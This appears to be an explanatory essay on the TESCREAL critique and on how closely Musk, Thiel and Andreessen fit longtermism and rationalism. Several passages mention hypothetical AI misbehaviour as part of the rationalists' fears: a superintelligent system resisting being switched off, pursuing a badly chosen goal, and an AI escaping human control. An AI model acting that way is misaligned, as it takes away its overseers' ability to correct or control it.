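# Do tech billionaires like Musk, Thiel and Andreessen represent longtermist and rationalist ideas?

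## What does the TESCREAL critique claim, and how have its targets answered?

Longtermism, rationalism and effective altruism are three overlapping movements that took shape in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area in the early twenty-first century. Their members write about how to reason well, how to do the most good with limited money and how to protect humanity's long-run future. Many work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the richest people in technology have funded these movements or praised their books, and critics have come to treat several tycoons as the movements' public representatives. The best known are Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal; and Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

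The most influential version of this criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In 2023 they began to group the three movements with four older ones in a single bundle called TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that this bundle explains why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

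A billionaire can "represent" a set of ideas in three senses. The ideas may have influenced him, for example if he read a book or went to a conference and came away worried about AI. He may hold them, which means accepting their central claims and acting on them even when that requires some sacrifice. Or the movement may accept him as a spokesman. Influence is far easier to show than belief, and a man can sincerely believe an idea even if the people who developed it reject him.

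### The seven ideologies

Transhumanists think people should use technology to live much longer, sharpen their minds or gain new senses, perhaps until they become "posthuman". Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its institute in 1988 and gave the movement a libertarian slant, with a belief in free markets and growth without natural limits. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to overtake human intelligence fairly soon and cause a sharp break in history. Modern cosmism comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who in his 2010 manifesto looks forward to uploaded minds spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.

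Rationalism here refers to the community that formed around LessWrong, a site Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and not to the philosophy of Descartes. Rationalists study probability and common errors of human judgement in order to form truer beliefs and make better decisions. Yudkowsky had earlier founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and AI has been the community's main worry from the start. Its members fear that engineers will build a system much more capable than people before learning how to make its goals match people's, and that such a system would resist any attempt to switch it off.

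Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to find out what helps others most, and then do it. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord were central to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which formed in Oxford in 2011. The movement's first concern was global poverty, and one of its early ideas was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job to donate the salary. The movement later devoted a growing share of its attention to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

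Longtermism grew out of that shift. MacAskill defines it as the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument has three premises: future people matter as much as people alive now, there may be vastly more of them, and present actions can affect how their lives go. The strong version makes the long-run future the overriding priority. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows Gebru and Torres's paper section by section, quotes Hilary Greaves and MacAskill on the implication that one may judge an action without considering its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years.

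In the arithmetic behind the strong version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, which gives 10^50 expected lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, would then be worth 10^30 lives, more than the hundred billion times a billion (10^20) that Bostrom gives. With numbers of this size, almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost any good done for people alive today. Critics find that conclusion monstrous, and many longtermists are uncomfortable with it.

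### The argument from eugenics to AGI

Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Torres spent years as a longtermist before turning against the movement. They began collaborating in late 2022, and the journal *First Monday* published their paper in April 2024. The acronym started as shorthand because, as Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they kept having to write in their drafts that Bostrom was a transhumanist, had been an extropian, expected the singularity and had helped found longtermism, which made the sentences unreadable.

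Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The paper's argument begins by tracing transhumanism to eugenics. Eugenics, which Francis Galton named in 1883, aimed to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. California sterilised people under a eugenics programme from 1909 until 1979. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals would choose enhancement for themselves and genetic engineering would achieve in one generation what took selective breeding many.

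They also point to attitudes that they think survived the change of method. Some leading figures in the bundle have cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, with approval. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a score for community members that took points off for an IQ below 120. This is better evidence than the family tree, because Cremer's report concerns a recent practice at a central organisation, while the origin of a word in Huxley's career doesn't show what its users now believe. Neither kind of evidence bears directly on the donors. David Z. Morris, a warm admirer of the paper, writes in *What is TESCREALism?* that its link between eugenics and AI as tools of human improvement is underexplored and "maybe strained".

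Gebru and Torres also point to overlap between the movements' people and institutions. Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both took part in the extropian movement. Bostrom's institute in Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Goertzel once worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Gebru and Torres see the same story of salvation and doom in all seven movements, in which an AGI with the right values would end suffering and take humanity to the stars, while one with the wrong values would kill everyone. They argue that both outcomes encourage people to build AGI, because the hope of utopia makes it worth building and the threat of apocalypse becomes a reason to trust only the right team with the work.

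Gebru and Torres argue that engineers cannot test a machine for safety when nobody has said what it is for, so they want researchers to build narrow, well-defined systems. They add that talk of extinction lets companies call themselves safety organisations while harming people now through biased systems and badly paid data work.

The last part of the case is about money. Jaiswal lists eight current or former billionaires whom the paper describes as subscribing to these ideologies or to their techno-utopian vision: Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Globaia, following a table in the paper, sorts six of them under particular ideologies but lists Altman and Andreessen under none of the seven.

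| Person | Ideology | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Longtermism | Called MacAskill's longtermist book a close match for his philosophy |
| Thiel | Rationalism | Gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million; backed DeepMind early |
| Tallinn | Rationalism | Backed DeepMind early; co-founded two institutes on existential risk |
| Buterin | Rationalism | Ranks among MIRI's top donors |
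| Moskovitz | Effective altruism | Funds the movement through Open Philanthropy |
| Bankman-Fried | Effective altruism | Earned to give; his firms invested $500 million in Anthropic |
| Andreessen | None of the seven | Put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a time |

The entries offer very different kinds of evidence. Musk's is a brief statement of belief. Thiel's is a record of payments, which shows that he once thought the work worth supporting but not what he thinks now. Some of the links are weaker still. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety under Musk's company xAI because the center's director advises xAI. Jaiswal also repeats the paper's claim that these men have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle, but the sums Globaia itemises total about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it from a joint pledge to OpenAI and Bankman-Fried's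 stake in Anthropic.

Gebru and Torres write that these ideologies drive the race to AGI, but that many people working towards AGI do not share them or even know how close they are to these ideologies. Popular versions of the argument tend to omit this caveat. The claim is about the people who set the goals and fund the work.

Who counts as a "TESCREAList" is less settled. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, from June 2023, Torres first defines the word as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The looser definition would include someone whose only link was a donation to each of two movements. In a later defence, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres instead requires that a person want to bring about a posthuman species, whether by transforming people or by replacing them,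 but adds that Gebru may read the term differently. This condition is clearer, but it picks out a different group. It could include someone who wants posthumans in space but rejects everything MacAskill or Yudkowsky has written, and it would exclude an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and has no interest in creating posthumans.

### The replies

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine close to effective altruism, is the fullest answer. Brennan grants that the critics have identified assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants can and should settle other stars. Outsiders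 who read either man without this background will be lost, and the acronym can help them.

Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice what the parties share, such as elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and might fairly call it all liberal democracy, but would be wrong to infer a Republican's policies from a Democrat's. Brennan thinks Torres keeps making this mistake by confusing the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it. An effective altruist may accept the case for worrying about AI but have no interest in enhancement or space.

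Brennan takes that point further. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years can be alarmed without any theory about trillions of future people. The disagreement is then mostly about facts, and a billionaire's fear of AI is poor evidence that he is a longtermist.

Brennan also denies that the movements act on their wildest thought experiments. Philosophers of every school invent repugnant cases to test principles, and longtermists mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan writes that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud, but condemnation after the collapse does not settle whether the movement's reasoning had encouraged his gamble. Brennan ends by attacking Torres's hostility to economic growth and new technology, which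 has no bearing on whether the seven movements belong together.

Torres replies that nobody said the seven ideologies were identical, and compares them to spots on a wall map of ideologies, six feet by four. The seven are separate up close but merge from across the room, while Gebru and Torres are more than five feet away from them on the map. Torres's example is Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Both want superintelligence eventually, both want its descendants to fill the universe, and both have said they could accept the end of the human species under some conditions. They differ over whether the machine must first share human values. Torres attributes the rest of their hostility to the narcissism of small differences. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute, DAIR, repeats Torres's judgement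 that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. In May 2026, a month after a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's gate, RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reported that Torres still regarded the split as a family quarrel.

Brennan and Torres therefore agree more than their tone suggests. They differ over how closely to distinguish between supporters of a posthuman future. Someone who rejects that future entirely can reasonably group its supporters together, but deciding whether Andreessen speaks for Yudkowsky requires looking at their differences. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the AI research that Andreessen calls a moral duty, so no legislator could satisfy both.

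Torres's account also depends on how common these beliefs are, and the evidence for that is weak. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, but offers no survey. A reader who commented on the essay, also without a survey, guessed that the share was 5 to 10% of adults there and under 20% of employees at technology companies.

A harsher reply came from the left. In a 2023 essay, the sociologist James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, now a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, called the critique a conspiracy theory. They share some of its criticisms of the philosophies and more of its criticisms of the tycoons. But they object that the acronym treats movements with incompatible tenets as the creed of a cabal and leaves out each one's progressive wing. They also fear that blanket condemnation will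 discourage the left from thinking about the future just when new technologies make it necessary. They still objected to the term in July 2025, when they explained why on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025).

Torres replies that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before the critics had published anything on the subject, and relied on a handful of social media posts. The label "conspiracy theory" is also too strong, because a conspiracy theory has to allege secret coordination, and Gebru and Torres base their case on public donations, shared offices and signed manifestos.

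Some effective altruists agreed that the movements overlap. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one commenter on the essay called the charge of conspiracy thinking bad faith. The commenter conceded that including cosmism was a stretch, but said the links among transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians, rationalists and effective altruists were obvious and that all five labels fitted Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The commenter also saw real support for "liberal eugenics" in these circles and cited a whole chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as proof. Another member checked the book and found that the chapter surveys five routes to superintelligence. Only one section covers biological enhancement, and a single paragraph dismisses selective breeding as slow and politically fraught. The claim of overlap therefore held up better than the eugenics example, but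 it concerns thinkers and organisers, and neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom is a billionaire.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, another post on the forum, applies the genealogical method to the critics themselves, tracing their talk of millenarian cults to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. This argument has the same flaw as the argument from Huxley, since a charge can have odd origins and still be true.

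### Academic reception and rival explanations

Scholars have adopted the term faster than they have tested it. The *Oxford Research Encyclopedia* has an entry on it, *TESCREAL*, which is a sign of acceptance, but Torres, who coined the word, wrote the entry. In the summary, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, has called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and objects that it ignores other strands in the history of the field.

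In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) cite Gebru and Torres for the claim that AI safety descends from eugenics. They had a language model sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% over that period. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject. This bears on the complaint that safety research neglects present harms, but the study's design favours that result because each paper could have only one main category and the definition of "ethics" already included discrimination. The study has no data on what funders believe. A better way to test whether the TESCREAL movements belong together may be to adapt the work of Roytburg and Miller (2026), whom Silva and Oduro cite for mapping co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers. A similar map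 of donors, boards and members across the seven movements would show how far their communities overlap.

Other writers explain the same men without the seven ideologies. In *What Tech Calls Thinking* (2020), Adrian Daub, a literary scholar at Stanford, traced the industry's favourite ideas, among them disruption, genius and the value of failure, to older sources such as Joseph Schumpeter and Ayn Rand. He argued that technology leaders use shallow versions of these ideas to dignify what they already wanted to do. If Daub is right, a billionaire's praise for a philosophy book is weak evidence of why he acts as he does.

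The journalist Gil Duran focuses on politics in *The Nerd Reich* (2026) and in his newsletter of the same name, which covers what he calls tech authoritarianism and the "network state", a plan for online communities to acquire land and govern themselves. On this view, the main thing to explain is a bid for power, and anti-democratic thought may matter more than longtermist philosophy from Oxford. Torres treats "Nerd Reich" and TESCREAL as names for roughly the same phenomenon, but the two accounts need different evidence. Testing Duran's account would mean tracing campaign donations and land purchases, rather than looking for a decision that a borrowed idea had changed, as Daub's would require.

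## How close are Musk and Thiel to longtermism and rationalism?

Musk's reputation as a longtermist rests largely on two posts from 2022. In one, on 2 August, Musk (2022) responded to MacAskill's announcement of his book *What We Owe the Future*: "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." The book didn't go on sale in the United States until two weeks later, though Musk may have read an advance copy. The announcement gave MacAskill's mild definition of longtermism, not the strong version, and many people who would never call themselves longtermists could accept the mild one. MacAskill has also expressed alarm that people take longtermism for Musk's worldview.

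Musk also shared a post that linked to Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" and called it likely the most important paper ever written. The paper is much more demanding to read than MacAskill's announcement, and anyone who stops halfway through will draw the wrong conclusion. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* lists Musk, Thiel and Tallinn among the technology magnates who have shown an interest in Bostrom's ideas.

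### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates that each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, forfeits 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 every second. The supercluster has roughly 10^13 stars, and machines around a single star might perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs about 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 simulated minds at once and the supercluster 10^38. The estimate assumes that a life lasts about a century.

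Bostrom repeats the calculation for readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, this time assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for building everything as fast as possible. His reason is that a delay only shortens a very long future, while extinction cancels it. Suppose the settled future would last T years and humanity has a probability p of reaching it. A delay of d years loses p × d years of that future on average, and raising the probability by Δp gains Δp × T. The two are equal when d = (Δp / p) × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, so T is at least a billion, and p cannot exceed 1. Reducing the risk by one percentage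 point therefore justifies a delay of at least 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years, or ten million years, which is the figure Bostrom gives.

By the same formula, a six-month pause is worth the delay if it lowers the risk by even one chance in two billion. Bostrom tells utilitarians to replace their usual rule with "Minimize existential risk!"

The result depends on counting the creation of extra happy people as good. Bostrom also considers someone who cares only about people who are alive now or who will exist anyway. For that person, extinction would cut some forty years from each of about six billion lives, which is terrible but comparable with world poverty and disease. If people now alive have even a small chance of surviving to enjoy the settled universe, this person also has a reason to hurry, so that those people don't die of old age first. They then have to weigh speed against safety.

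### Musk's record

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is Elon Musk on Board With Effective Altruism* compared Musk's conduct with the philosophy he had praised and found the record "choppy". His early gifts to AI safety fit that philosophy best, and they are the clearest case of a borrowed idea changing what he did with his money. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Five months later he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, which spent $1.5 million of it on a research centre led by Bostrom.

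OpenAI is harder to classify. Musk co-founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and he gave it about $40 million before leaving its board in 2018. He wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind. But many people who shared his fears about AI thought another laboratory would make a race more likely. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, objected within days that publishing powerful AI for anyone to use could be reckless if controlling it was as hard as Bostrom believed.

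In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bostrom's arithmetic clearly supports such a pause. But Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and he announced it publicly in July. A longtermist could defend both acts by arguing that if others won't stop, the most careful developer should be in the lead.

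That defence requires xAI to be unusually careful, and it has not been. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on Musk's social network. The next day the company released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic protested publicly. The Future of Life Institute, which had distributed Musk's money ten years earlier, gave xAI a D in its safety index that summer. In January 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after users got Grok to make sexualised images of women and children.

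Musk has since returned to the position of the 2023 letter, backing the call for a slowdown that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September 2026. "Astronomical Waste" recommends supporting a slowdown that binds every company. Such a slowdown is also easy to support before anyone has to stop work, and it would suit any company that was behind.

Musk's plan to settle Mars has a longtermist purpose, since a self-sufficient colony could survive a disaster that destroyed civilisation on Earth. But he founded SpaceX in 2002, a year before Bostrom's paper and well before anyone used the word "longtermism", so he did not get the plan from the movement. Longtermists also don't generally make settling Mars their top priority. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* that a second planet helps only with disasters that would not strike both, and an AI that had escaped human control could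 follow people to Mars.

Musk's views on birth rates partly overlap with longtermism. He wrote in August 2022 that population collapse was a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. MacAskill's book also treats falling fertility as a threat, because fewer people means fewer researchers and perhaps centuries of stagnation. But most longtermists worry far more about AI and engineered pandemics, and they don't usually conclude that rich men should have many children, as Musk has.

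The cuts to USAID, the American aid agency, are the worst fit with longtermism and rationalism. In February 2025, while leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, Musk boasted that he had spent a weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". By March the administration had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes. Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* that the cuts, if they lasted, would cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030.

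An effective altruist would have opposed Musk's aid cuts, whether they cared about people now or people in a thousand years. Critics could see the cuts as longtermism in practice, since a strong longtermist may rank aid to the poor below preventing extinction. But Musk did not move the money to preventing extinction, and the cuts also reached work that longtermists value highly. He told the cabinet that his team had accidentally cancelled Ebola prevention, and officials disputed his claim that it had restored the work immediately.

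### What Thiel thought he was paying for

Thiel's connection to the rationalists is older and more personal than Musk's. He began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2005, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. A year later he, the institute and Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which became a meeting place for futurists and AI researchers. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* records that he put up $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations, joined the institute's advisory board and supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007.

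MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists the Thiel Foundation among donors of at least $500,000. Thiel's donations total about $1.6 million, which is now a tenth of what the largest donor has given, but they came when MIRI was small. *Thiel on AI and Racing with China* notes that he also spoke at an effective altruism summit in 2013.

Thiel gave his own account of the break at the Oxford Union in January 2023, and *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage. He remembered the institute as pushing "a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", with some care needed to keep the machines friendly. By 2015 he felt that its people no longer wanted to move fast and that it had become something like an "escapist Burning Man camp". In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in "Death with Dignity" that humanity would not solve the problem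 of controlling AI and should aim to die with a little more dignity. He posted the essay on April Fools' Day, but the pessimism was real, and Thiel took it as proof that transhumanists had turned into Luddites.

This account is only partly right. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, a profile of Thiel from the institute's early years, describes the institute's main goal as making sure that smarter-than-human machines would be friendly to people. Yudkowsky had been writing about that problem since 2001. Thiel was therefore funding a safety organisation from the start, whatever he hoped it would become. But the institute's approach did change. In 2005 it hoped to build a friendly AI itself, and by 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. That change gave a donor who mainly wanted the AI built good reason to leave.

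Thiel may not have changed his values. His foundation has funded research into life extension as well as AI, and someone who hopes to escape death has the same reason to want fast progress that Bostrom attributed to people who care about those already alive. This is a guess about Thiel's reasoning, but it would explain how he could sit on Yudkowsky's advisory board without ever believing that one percentage point of safety was worth a ten-million-year delay.

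### How fear of catastrophe leads to the Antichrist

Thiel has since built a religious argument against his former allies. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs it from his interviews. The argument starts from the work of René Girard, a literary theorist who taught at Stanford when Thiel was a student there. Girard held that people learn what to want by copying one another, so they end up fighting over the same things. He thought older societies eased this tension by turning on a scapegoat, and that Christianity took away that remedy by revealing the scapegoat's innocence.

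Thiel's remedy is growth, because rivals can both gain when there is more to share. If growth stops, politics becomes a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and a strong ruler looks attractive. Thiel believes that technology outside computing has stagnated for decades, and he sees AI as the one large exception. On this view, slowing AI would remove the last large source of growth.

Thiel argues that fear of nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI gives people reason to accept strict control over research. Because work banned in one country can move to another, he expects them to ask for global rules and a power able to enforce them. That power would have no rival to check it, and its subjects could not escape across a border. Thiel identifies this world state, or whoever takes it over, with the Antichrist, a false saviour whose slogan, "peace and safety", he finds in 1 Thessalonians 5:3.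 He treats the worldwide deference to America's drug and nuclear regulators as an early form of this world state.

Much of this makes sense without the theology. Bostrom argued in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation, survival might require intrusive surveillance and effective global government. He treated the drawbacks of such a system as serious and did not say that the world should build it now. Longtermists also count a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, since it could destroy humanity's potential without killing anyone. Thiel agrees with them that tyranny would be this kind of catastrophe, but disagrees about which danger is nearer.

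Thiel also differs from longtermists and rationalists about AI. He grants that apocalyptic fears about it deserve attention, but he compares its likely effect to that of the internet in the late 1990s. If he is right, a global authority to control AI would do far more harm than good. But growth and liberty depend on preventing superintelligence if Yudkowsky is right that the first one would probably kill everyone. Thiel's quotations from Girard and the Bible don't help settle which of them is right.

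The weakest step in Thiel's argument is the move from international rules to a world state. Governments have restricted chemical and nuclear weapons by treaty for decades and remain rivals. Thiel could answer that nuclear regulation helped stifle nuclear power, but that is evidence of stagnation rather than of world government. *EA as Antichrist* adds that the verse about "peace and safety" usually serves as a warning against complacency. On that reading, it better describes people who say AI will be fine.

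In four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, Thiel applied the argument to specific people. In the first, he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that in the second he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want world government to stop science. He has said elsewhere that the Antichrist would probably appear as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, "as an effective altruist".

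Yudkowsky's published proposals contradict part of the charge. They would severely restrict one technology, and enforcing them would take a great deal of state power, but they would not end science. In *The Atlantic* that autumn, he called for an international treaty that would bind every company at once and stop the race for superintelligence. When he demanded a shutdown in *Time* in 2023, he suggested a possible exception for AI trained only on problems in biology.

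Thiel's published essays are milder than the lectures. In *Voyages to the End of the World* (First Things, November 2025), he and Sam Wolfe trace the Antichrist through Francis Bacon, Jonathan Swift, the comic *Watchmen* and the manga *One Piece*. They recall a 1946 film, *One World or None?*, which presented world government as the only escape from atomic war. Thiel and Wolfe rephrase the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and say that a Christian should answer "Neither" and hope for new technologies and a third way. They do not say how anyone would control a dangerous technology under this third way.

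Their second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, August/September 2026), argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and saw an Antichrist figure in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. The essay mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and doesn't mention Yudkowsky or effective altruism. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) presents the essay's Antichrist as a regulator of technology and climate, but that reading depends on the lectures.

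Lichtenberg objects that the Antichrist Thiel describes looks just like the officials who might regulate his investments, including Palantir, the data-analysis company he co-founded. The resemblance is a reason to suspect Thiel's motives, though Lichtenberg accepts that his interest in theology may be sincere. Whatever his motives, Thiel does not speak for the rationalists, since he tells audiences that their movement's founder serves the Antichrist.

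### Neoreaction: contact and agreement

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic school of thought associated with the programmer Curtis Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land. Yarvin, who began blogging in 2007 as Mencius Moldbug, wants a state run like a company, under a chief executive with the powers of a king. Critics often treat neoreaction as the political side of rationalism, with Thiel as the link between them.

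Thiel's firm Founders Fund invested in Tlon, the software company Yarvin co-founded in 2013. In emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin said he had been "coaching" Thiel and described him as "fully enlightened". These were Yarvin's boasts to a third person, and they are better evidence of the two men's closeness than of Thiel's beliefs.

Thiel shares Yarvin's low opinion of democracy but, judging by his public statements, not his plan to replace it with a strongman. In 2009 Thiel wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. But when Barton Gellman of *The Atlantic* asked him about Yarvin's plan in 2023, Thiel said it wouldn't work and would end up looking like Xi's China or Putin's Russia.

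Yarvin first came into contact with the rationalists by commenting on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote before LessWrong existed. In 2010 he debated Hanson in public about governing by prediction markets. Michael Anissimov, once media director of Yudkowsky's institute, became a neoreactionary writer. So the two circles overlapped, and neoreactionaries found readers among rationalists who prided themselves on hearing out unpopular arguments.

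Few LessWrong readers joined the neoreactionaries. In a 2016 survey of the site's users, 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.92%, called themselves neoreactionaries. The survey covered only people who chose to answer, and some neoreactionaries had left for their own sites by then, so it is weak evidence of how far their ideas had spread. In 2013, after TechCrunch linked the two groups, Yudkowsky rejected the association and said his community was explicitly on the side of the Enlightenment.

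Alexander, the most widely read rationalist after Yudkowsky, published a long "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" the same year. He examined the neoreactionaries' historical claims and argued that monarchies had not been safer or more stable than democracies. Critics point to a private email he wrote in February 2014, which its recipient, Topher Brennan, made public in 2021. In it he said that neoreactionaries had some valuable insights mixed with a lot of nonsense, and that "human biodiversity", their term for supposed genetic differences between races in traits such as intelligence, was "probably partially correct".

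The email is damaging because Alexander asked for secrecy, which suggests that his public writing left out part of what he thought. Critics can fairly use it to show that a leading rationalist took neoreactionary ideas about race seriously. But it is about race and the value of reading neoreactionaries, not how to govern, and Alexander did not privately retract the case against monarchy he made in the FAQ. The email is not evidence that he, or the readers who answered the survey, shared Yarvin's wish for a king.

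## Why do Andreessen and other accelerationists attack effective altruism?

Thiel's case against his former allies is partly religious, while Andreessen's is more worldly. Andreessen believes that people who warn of an AI catastrophe are holding back a technology that would save lives, and that their warnings help large companies shut out small ones. He also has a financial stake in the outcome, because his firm invests in AI start-ups.

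### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) explains the demand for AI rules with a model that economists drew from American Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" wanted a ban because they made their money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who fear that AI will kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. He expects the bootleggers to win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Reformers wanted it to break up banks that were "too big to fail", he writes, but the same banks are now much larger.

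Andreessen calls the fear that AI will want to kill people a category error. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it can no more want to kill someone than a toaster can. He also asks what evidence would prove the fear wrong, and complains that people who hold it rarely answer.

The toaster argument misses what Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear, which is that a system far more capable than a chess program could pursue a badly chosen goal as effectively as the program pursues a win. Neither expects software to come alive or hate anyone, and a chess program beats its opponents without having any feelings about them. Andreessen has a stronger point when he asks for testable claims, because theories about machines that don't exist yet are hard to check. But his own assurance that people will always control AI is equally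 hard to check.

Andreessen then questions the believers' motives. He suggests that some people who build AI exaggerate its dangers to make their own work seem important, and that others are paid to worry about them. He says the rest have formed an apocalyptic cult whose rich donors until recently included Bankman-Fried. Gebru and Torres also compare the movement to a religion, but Andreessen is not their ally. Later in the essay, he treats concern about biased or hateful AI output as a pretext for censorship. He calls the people who raise this concern "AI alignment", although Yudkowsky's circle had long used that term for the problem of matching a machine's goals to people's.

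Like Andreessen, Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, doesn't expect AI to kill everyone. But he objects that calling the people who do a "cult" doesn't answer the question. He also points out that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely patient and compassionate when praising it, but as only code when someone else calls it dangerous.

### The cost of delay

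Four months later Andreessen published a broader statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen 2023). It lists a dozen names for what he calls a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology. "Existential risk" comes first, and the list also includes "sustainability" and "tech ethics", which is Gebru's field. The manifesto never mentions effective altruism by name, but it offers a rival account of how to do good. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. If so, founding a company may help strangers more than giving money away. But the estimate is an average across many inventions, so it is weak evidence about one that might also do enormous harm.

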